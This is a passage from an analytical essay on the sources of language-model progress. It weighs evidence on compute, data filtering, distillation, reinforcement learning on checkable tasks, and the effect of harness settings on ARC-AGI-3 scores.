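| Compute's share of GPT-4.5's score | 88% | 76% | 72% |

With 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute explains about three quarters of the gain rather than all of it. It is still the largest contributor, but its share of the top score no longer rises from the first period to the last. The right-hand column deserves less weight because Epoch AI inferred its compute figure from GPT-4.5's test scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a figure derived from scores can't independently show how scores depend on compute.

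Starting from Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the growth in compute. From that model to GPT-4.5, compute grew about 250-fold on the middle estimate, or 8 doublings, compared with 2.9 from shared methods. But the study's first period evidently omits GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2 70B, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew only about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, only slightly more than shared methods contributed.

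Because their figures for closed models were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose sizes came from LifeArchitect. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and they report that scaling was still the dominant source of progress. But this check relies on the inflated figure for DeepSeek-V3. If only active parameters are counted, compute would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, or roughly a quarter. The published table for this check also contains a mistake, because its entries add up to 1.2 but the stated total is 2.5.

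All these recalculations use the coefficient of 0.79, which would change if the data set were corrected. Overstating the compute of the largest models makes extra compute look less useful than it is, so the true coefficient may be higher. But the estimate was only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. The 95% interval for the full sample runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this interval means compute could account for anything from two fifths of the gain to all of it.

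### What the equation can't separate

Companies with more compute also tend to have better data and more experienced staff. The regression's developer term accounts for this only if a company's advantage stays constant. If a company improves its data every year while also buying more chips, some of the effect of better data will be counted as an effect of compute. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5 to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations".

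Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

Good methods seem to help more with mathematics than with general exam questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain from shared methods was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on the general exam questions. The gap in efficiency between models from the same developer was also larger, at 186-fold compared with 41-fold.

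### How high a model can score for its compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score a developer can realistically expect from a given amount of pre-training compute after good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested over 2,000 more models themselves, covering releases up to March 2026.

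They defined this ceiling as the score that only 2% of models with the same compute exceed. The single best score would be a poor guide because one odd model can set it. A model called Benchmaxx, built on a base model with a billion parameters, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. Somebody may have trained Benchmaxx on the test questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the gap.

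They fitted an S-shaped curve for the ceiling to the models of one period and then checked whether about 98% of the next period's models fell below it. For 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 2 70B took, the results were:

| Test | What it covers | Ceiling | Movement over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Stable |
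| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Some rise at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 54% | Clear rise |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is lenient, since even a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average across the six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The main comparison also covers less than a year, from mid-2024 to March 2025. Still, the ceilings mostly held for the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, again with mathematics as the main exception.

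This agrees with the regression, in which shared methods brought no further gain on MMLU-Pro after mid-2024. Both studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

Know-how can still matter a lot when the ceiling is stable, because two developers with equal compute can get very different scores below it. Post-training adds little on MMLU-Pro, where models that have only been pre-trained already score near the ceiling, but such models score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that compute is the only driver, and they note that a new kind of method could raise the ceilings.

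Progress has varied by subject. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases probably came from compute, since developers now train models of this size on much more text. But the mathematics ceiling also rose among models trained with the same amount of compute, mainly when that amount was large.

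Among frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found that scores on a hard subset of GPQA rose clearly with pre-training compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although it probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For a developer with a fixed pre-training budget, know-how thus seems to have brought larger gains in mathematics than on tests that depend mostly on knowledge.

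## How much of the gain comes from better data

Much of a developer's know-how goes into choosing and preparing training text. Adding more text is part of scaling, but better text can raise a model's scores with the same amount of compute. Studies that divide progress into compute and everything else therefore count the gain from better text as algorithmic.

According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), scaling laws generally assume that the quality of the training text stays fixed, although the value of filtering depends on the compute budget. A strict filter leaves a small, clean collection, so a developer with a large compute budget must train on the same pages many times, which helps less with each pass.

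### Changing only the text

In the clearest experiments, researchers train identical models on equal amounts of different text. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to produce FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. They had a Llama 3 model rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small program to imitate the ratings. They kept only the pages it rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, and called this smaller collection FineWeb-Edu.

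Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, kept the whole training recipe the same and compared data sets in 416 experiments. Their best filter was a simple program that scores a page by its words and pairs of words. They trained it to give higher scores to pages resembling either popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations or answers to instructions. They kept the top-scoring 10% of the pages that had passed earlier cleaning to form DCLM-Baseline, a data set of 3.8 trillion tokens.

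| Change of text | Parameters and tokens, equal for both models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu | 1.71 billion, 350 billion | MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu | 1.71 billion, 350 billion | ARC, school science questions | 46% | 57% |
| FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion, 280 billion | MMLU | 37.3% | 50.8% |

The two teams ran MMLU differently, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The last row shows a gain of 13.5 points at equal compute. When Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about nine times as many tokens, its score rose by 12.9 points, from 50.8% to 63.7%, though that run also included extra code and mathematics. At this size, choosing the better of two carefully filtered collections raised the score about as much as using nine times the compute.

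Intuition has been a poor guide to data quality. Li and colleagues found that filters trained to prefer Wikipedia did much worse than their own filter, and that human judgments of quality had limited value. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all years of the archive and found that, in a 2013 portion, the 10% of text they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed. Developers have to find out what works by experiment, and the FineWeb team's test runs took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. Small experiments are fairly reliable, though. Ten data sets ranked in largely the same order on models with about 400 million parameters as on models with 7 billion.

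The best mixture of sources depends on how the web text is filtered. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site. Their main score, an average over 22 tests scaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100, rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for an older web collection but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline. Models trained only on DCLM-Baseline were weak at code and mathematics, so the team added data for both to its largest training run.

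These gains could partly come from training text that resembles the tests. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model, its score did not fall. Copied questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a filter can still favour the style and subjects of exams. Penedo and colleagues found that the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic writing better than the model trained on FineWeb, but predicted ordinary web text worse.

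A study based on loss can therefore miss much of the benefit of better data. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that better training text hardly improves loss on a fixed collection of text, so better data can't explain much of the well-known estimate that compute needs halve every eight months. FineWeb-Edu's advantage on Wikipedia suggests that better data may explain some of it, because the estimate relied partly on loss on Wikipedia articles.

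### Text from experts and from other models

Companies also pay specialists to write questions, answers and worked solutions. The AI researcher Beren Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about a billion dollars each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Byrnes infers that such text improves the best models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions on it. Developers evidently believe it does, but they haven't published controlled tests measuring the size of the effect.

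Models can also write training text, for example by rephrasing existing pages or inventing exercises. A reader of Byrnes's essay notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had a model rephrase texts on mathematics and general knowledge, which worked better than training repeatedly on the originals. Another reader objects to calling this data progress, because better algorithms produce the better text. Generating the text also takes compute, so the same improvement could be credited to data, algorithms or compute.

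Distillation is the clearest case of this problem. Epoch AI's review of algorithmic progress gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute. Counting only that 3% gives a 33-fold saving, but nobody could have made DistilBERT without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

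The saving grows if one large model serves several small ones. With ten small models, each one's share of BERT's training compute would be 10 units. Adding 3 units for its own training makes 13, a saving of about eightfold. Which figure is right depends on the question, because a developer who already has the large model needs only 3 more units, while one starting from nothing needs 103.

Filtering also uses compute that the 6*ND* rule leaves out. Running the small rating program over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, while training the 1.71-billion-parameter test model on 350 billion tokens would take about 2,300 at the speed of Li and colleagues' training runs. The rule also omits the compute Meta used to train the Llama 3 model that supplied the original ratings. However, anyone can now download the finished collection without repeating the filtering.

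Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling, by about threefold a year on one estimate. One reader replied that distillation should bring only a single improvement, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the large models keep improving, so a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer one might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. If he is right, compute used to train the largest models continues to improve small ones, even when the small models' own training compute barely changes.

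### Millidge's argument

Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress, and that they should track compute, algorithms and data separately. In his experience, few recent changes to methods have had a massive effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and an intermediate stage of training on selected text, and both depend heavily on data. Meanwhile, developers have moved from training on almost uncurated web pages to training on text aimed at the tasks they use to test their models.

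His main example is Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers its design and training practically identical to those of Llama 2, yet it performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a larger and better-targeted dataset. He suspects Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

The example doesn't hold compute fixed. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model took about 18 times as much compute as a Llama 2 model of the same size. Millidge believes that training on an unlimited supply of text like Llama 2's would take vastly more compute to produce the same result. He may well be right, but he offers no measurement and admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes".

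He does propose a good test. Researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on data from 2022 and from 2025, with the same compute for all four models. Others have done this kind of swap with chess programs and SAT solvers. As in those cases, the result might show that part of the gain needs both the new design and the new data.

Without that test, comparisons between laboratories are hard to interpret. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, with roughly a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as evidence of better methods. The scores also fit Byrnes's explanation, which is that about a quarter of Gopher's training text came from a collection of 4 million books, giving it some 20 times as much book text as the other two families had.

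Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on older and newer network designs, is more sceptical of Millidge's claim. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he guesses that improving the text without adding more of it made training two to four times as efficient between GPT-2 and its recent imitations. He finds Millidge's claim more plausible for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

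Epoch AI's reviewer, Anson Ho, leans towards Millidge but isn't sure his view fits the numbers, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress. In Ho's own statistical work, most of the gain seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result. He also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that need scale.

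### A small model with GPT-3's compute

Ho compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train. The comparison implied that GPT-3, with its own methods and data, would have needed about 40 to 4,000 times as much compute to match the newer model's MMLU score. That works out to a two- to fivefold gain each year over the five years between the models.

GPT-3's poor balance between model size and training text explains very little of the gain. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model could have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute, which is only a 1.6-fold improvement.

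Distillation could explain much more. Counted in doublings, a saving as large as DistilBERT's would cover nearly all of a 40-fold gain but only about two fifths of a 4,000-fold gain. This is only an illustration, because DistilBERT is a very different kind of model and OpenAI hasn't published how much of gpt-oss-20b's training text came from larger models. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b, unlike GPT-3, to reason before answering, so data can't explain all of the remaining gain. The comparison between the two models shows how much a developer can now achieve with GPT-3's compute if larger models already exist.

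### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a small, open program for training a chatbot from scratch. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip. He says he could now train a model on eight H100 chips in 3.04 hours, for about $73, and beat GPT-2's average on 22 tests.

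The arithmetic is correct, since 32 × 168 × $8 is $43,008, and dividing by $73 gives a factor of 589. The chip count is doubtful, though. Google's $8 price was for a device containing four chips, so Karpathy must mean 32 such devices. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the original cost was under $11,000 and the factor is about 150.

Byrnes splits the factor of 600 as follows. He presents this as a guess that he did not check in detail.

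| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Together | 600 | 100% |

The hardware figure is easy to check. According to Gundlach, the Google device could do 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for $8 an hour. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for $3 an hour, so a dollar buys 6.3 times as much computation. Gundlach gets a factor of 11 because he uses about twice that speed for the H100.

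Better algorithms and data together should reduce the amount of computation needed. Karpathy's run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 billion tokens of text, but OpenAI did not report how many passes it made through them. Ten passes would take 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and twenty would take 1.9 × 10²¹, so the saving would be between 22-fold and 44-fold. Byrnes's figure of 5 × 8 = 40 is near the top of that range.

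These totals don't show how to divide the 40 between algorithms and data. Byrnes justifies the 8 by noting that OpenAI collected GPT-2's text from pages linked on Reddit, whereas nanochat used the much more carefully selected FineWeb-Edu. But GPT-2 was also trained on the same text at least ten times, if the usual estimates are right. Fresh text of the same quality would have helped too, and Gundlach suspects that this accounts for part of the apparent gain from data.

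Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that the project's first version, also trained on FineWeb-Edu, needed about 12 hours to pass GPT-2 on the same kind of hardware. Better methods and better use of the chips cut that time about fourfold in under four months, with no change of data. In March 2026 the project switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Better text can still reduce training time, but at this stage the other improvements reduced it more.

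### How much text is left

Human-written text is limited, and filtering greatly reduces the usable supply. Li and colleagues started from an archive of 240 trillion tokens, which covers Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, and kept 1.6% of it. FineWeb's milder filters left 15 trillion tokens of English text, about as much as Meta used for Llama 3. Neither archive includes most books, private documents or transcripts of speech.

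Estimates of when the supply of text will run out are rough. *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that discusses Millidge's essay, gives a range of 2028 to 2031 but cites no source. A simple calculation leads to a similar date. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers increase model size and training text at the same rate, they need twice as much text each year. Starting from Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, they would need about 250 trillion in 2028, more than the whole unfiltered archive contains. If they use only text as good as DCLM-Baseline, the archive is already too small.

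Developers can also get more out of the text they have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments in which text is scarce but compute is plentiful. In a test on mathematical web pages, combining the predictions of several models trained with repeated passes over about 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on all 73 billion, which is 17.5 times as much text. Most of the other experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the saving in text may be smaller at the scale of a frontier model. If the saving persists at that scale, a shortage of text would make progress depend even more on compute.

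## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as new uses of compute

Human-written text is limited, but a model can produce its own practice material for any task whose answers a program can check. Since 2024, developers have used a growing share of their compute for such practice, and they have also used more to let trained models reason at length before answering.

### Training on answers that a program can check

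Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model had already learned to predict text. Leaving out some refinements, one step of the training went like this:

1. The training program picked 48 problems, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. An attempt could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution.
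2. A checking program compared each final answer with the known one and gave the attempt a reward, say 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
3. For each problem, the training program subtracted the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward of each one. If four were right, the average was 0.25, so the right attempts got +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It then adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable.

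For programming tasks, the checker can run the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write an example solution, and nobody grades the reasoning. Habits such as checking a result become more common because they lead to right answers more often.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 99.7% for a model that solves it 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that is already fairly capable, and so far developers have got such models by spending heavily on pre-training. This may partly explain why the method did not transform language models earlier.

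### What o1 and R1 gained

OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 12%. The gain was much smaller on tests of knowledge. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists MMLU scores of 88.7% for GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1, although GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement.

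OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about R1, which it released in January 2025. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, without worked solutions to imitate. During this training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

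R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team corrected this. They first trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they trained it to imitate selected good answers, including some to ordinary writing tasks, and used a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. The finished R1 scored just under 80% on the AIME, so the extra stages improved its usefulness more than its mathematics.

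These gains come both from better reasoning and from writing far more before answering. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that the extra length contributed most in the first reasoning models. In his example, reinforcement learning improved the score somewhat when the number of tokens stayed the same, but improved it much more by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

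Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning raised the total training cost by only about 1%. But an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much to produce, and the developer pays that cost for every question.

### A new idea or another way to spend compute

The best reason to call reinforcement learning on checkable tasks a new idea is that it achieved so much with so little compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 3.75% more pre-training compute would lower a model's reducible loss by less than 1%. DeepSeek used the same amount for reinforcement learning and raised its model's score on a contest fivefold. If the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Several companies could have supplied the compute for this stage years earlier, although they had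 no pre-trained model as good as DeepSeek-V3 to apply it to.

Reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some tests, according to a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This makes it hard to count the Transformer as a discovery that scale alone does not explain without counting reasoning models too.

One argument for crediting compute is that nearly all the methods were old. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and Khatri and colleagues built their own training recipe by combining existing methods. Reasoning models use extra compute to learn and to work through a problem, which fits the advice in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". OpenAI's charts for o1 show its AIME score rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, both for training and for answering. On this view, the models improved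 because developers found two more ways to use compute.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they bear on different claims. A developer in 2023 using only that year's methods could have spent a larger budget on pre-training a larger model, but would not have matched o1's contest results at anything like o1's cost. Reasoning models are therefore evidence against the scale-alone claim if the "simple known methods" in that claim are the methods of 2023. They are much weaker evidence against Sutton's rule, which is to use search and learning in general rather than any particular method.

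### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases allow a rough test of the larger pre-trained model. GPT-4.5 came out in February after a very large pre-training run, and GPT-5 followed in August. In September, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

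GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pre-training compute would predict. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares it with eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, which Meta released within eight months and so presumably trained with similar methods. Extending their trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute gives roughly the scores that GPT-4.5 achieved, or slightly lower ones. But customers could get better results elsewhere. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

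Epoch AI explains this by arguing that post-training had become a much better use of money. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then the new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less. Epoch AI estimates a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute. With that saving, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

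Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the suitable training tasks and the compute for experiments. These experiments take more compute on a larger model because the model has to write so many attempts. Competition from Anthropic also put pressure on OpenAI not to delay. A smaller model is cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

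All of this is inferred from outside OpenAI, which has not published either model's training compute. The tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between tests. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run, which excludes any compute a larger model used to generate training text for GPT-5. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

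The comparison is still good evidence that the size of the final run does not determine how good a model is, and other companies' models support the same conclusion. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total, but according to Epoch AI most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for this kind of post-training is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

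### The shape of the curve

For pre-training, developers can predict roughly how far more compute will lower the loss. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to look for a similar rule for reinforcement learning. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. It followed an S-shaped curve:

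*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The team's best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 and a *B* of about 2. With an invented starting pass rate of 0.30 and an invented midpoint of 4,000 chip-hours, the formula gives:

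| Chip-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 36% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 46% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 55% |
| 16,000 | 94% | 59% |
| 32,000 | 98% | 61% |
| 64,000 | Over 99% | 61% |

The curve for reinforcement learning is steep in the middle and then flattens, after which extra compute adds almost nothing. Pre-training also has a limit, but its returns diminish much more gradually.

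Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extended the curve to 100,000 hours, and the later measurements lay close to it. However, the formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Using more compute in this run meant repeating the same set of about 53,000 problems, so some of the flattening may be due to a shortage of new problems.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, notes that researchers often confuse raising the ceiling with reaching it sooner. The experiments separate the two:

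| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A better rule for turning rewards into parameter changes | Much higher ceiling |
| Reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems per training step | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger starting model | Much higher ceiling |
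| Writing new attempts while the parameters are being updated | Mainly faster |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling the rewards | Mainly faster, or little effect |

The first row is the most striking because the change is a technical detail. One program writes the attempts and another adjusts the parameters, and small rounding differences between them had been distorting the training. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of compute would have taken the uncorrected version past 0.52.

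The separate effects do not simply add up, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed single improvements from the finished recipe, the ceiling usually stayed about the same and training became slower. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, although it helped a larger one. Some changes are also hard to classify. The study's summary lists the choice of problems among the changes that mainly affect speed, but in one experiment the ceiling rose when the program stopped repeating problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

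Several methods that looked best with little compute fell behind with more, and Khatri and colleagues present this as support for "The Bitter Lesson". But researchers still had to find the methods that scale, and in these experiments more compute could not always make up for a poor choice. Pre-training compute also makes later reinforcement learning more productive: a larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

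### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord is much more pessimistic about what further reinforcement learning can achieve. He starts from OpenAI's charts for o1, which have no numbers on the compute axis but seem to cover a hundredfold range. Over that range, more reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor, o3, covers roughly a 10,000-fold range and shows a rise from 26% to 88%.

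Ord then compares this with the hundredfold increases in pre-training compute between the early GPT generations. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more compute for answering. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so Ord concludes that matching the same gain would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

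One cause is that the model learns little from each attempt. A token of ordinary text can provide up to 16 bits of information early in pre-training and a few bits later on, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict of right or wrong, which provides at most one bit.

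Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain at first, because developers had been doing so little of it. The cost of doing ten times as much depends on the starting point:

| Reinforcement learning compute as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1%, Ord's illustration for o1 | 1.09 times |
| 3.75%, R1-Zero | 1.3 times |
| 100%, which xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4 | 5.5 times |

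Ord expected that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning after GPT-5, and that cheap gains would then end. Most further progress of this kind would have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

The millionfold estimate is fragile. It combines values read from one company's charts for one mathematics contest with rough exchange rates, one of which comes from experiments with a board game. A small change in any of the slopes would change the result enormously.

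In Khatri and colleagues' results, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with only four times the compute and then stops improving. OpenAI's scores rose over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so its researchers probably also changed the method, the problems or the starting model. Ord's slope would then describe the combined effect of compute and these other changes. The return on compute alone could be even lower than he thinks, and the return on better methods could be higher.

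Some readers replied that companies have strong commercial reasons to replace such an inefficient method, so they need not scale it a millionfold, and that they may already have better methods they keep secret. Others answered that researchers have worked on reinforcement learning for decades, and that a forecast should not assume a sudden 10- or 100-fold gain without evidence. Another reply was that pre-training still works, as GPT-4.5 suggests, so developers can go back to building larger starting models.

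Models kept improving after Ord wrote. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Kaliaperumal lists 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 97% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. OpenAI reported the first score, and an independent tester measured the second. Kaliaperumal warns that when developers train for a type of task, gains on tests of that task can overstate progress on others. The companies have not published compute figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the last jump that took little compute or a sign that Ord was too pessimistic.

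### More attempts and better memory

A model can also do better without further training by using more compute to answer. Kaliaperumal gave 100 school mathematics problems to a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model solved 58 when it answered each problem once, and 62 when it answered four times and its most common answer was counted. That difference is small enough to be chance. But at least one of the four answers was right for 79 problems, so the extra compute had often produced a right answer that the vote did not select. On tasks with a reliable checker, a user could have kept most of that gain.

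Larger effects have come from the software around a model, often called a harness, which decides what the model sees at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing a person's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%.

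OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% when the software kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Because the model was the same and wrote only a sixth as many tokens, neither more training compute nor longer answers can explain the gain.

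OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general settings that every customer can use to be fair, but not software built around the test. Scores achieved with such software can be very misleading. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

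In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own system for keeping hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for games that are not public, with each run's cost to the nearest $1,000:

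| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
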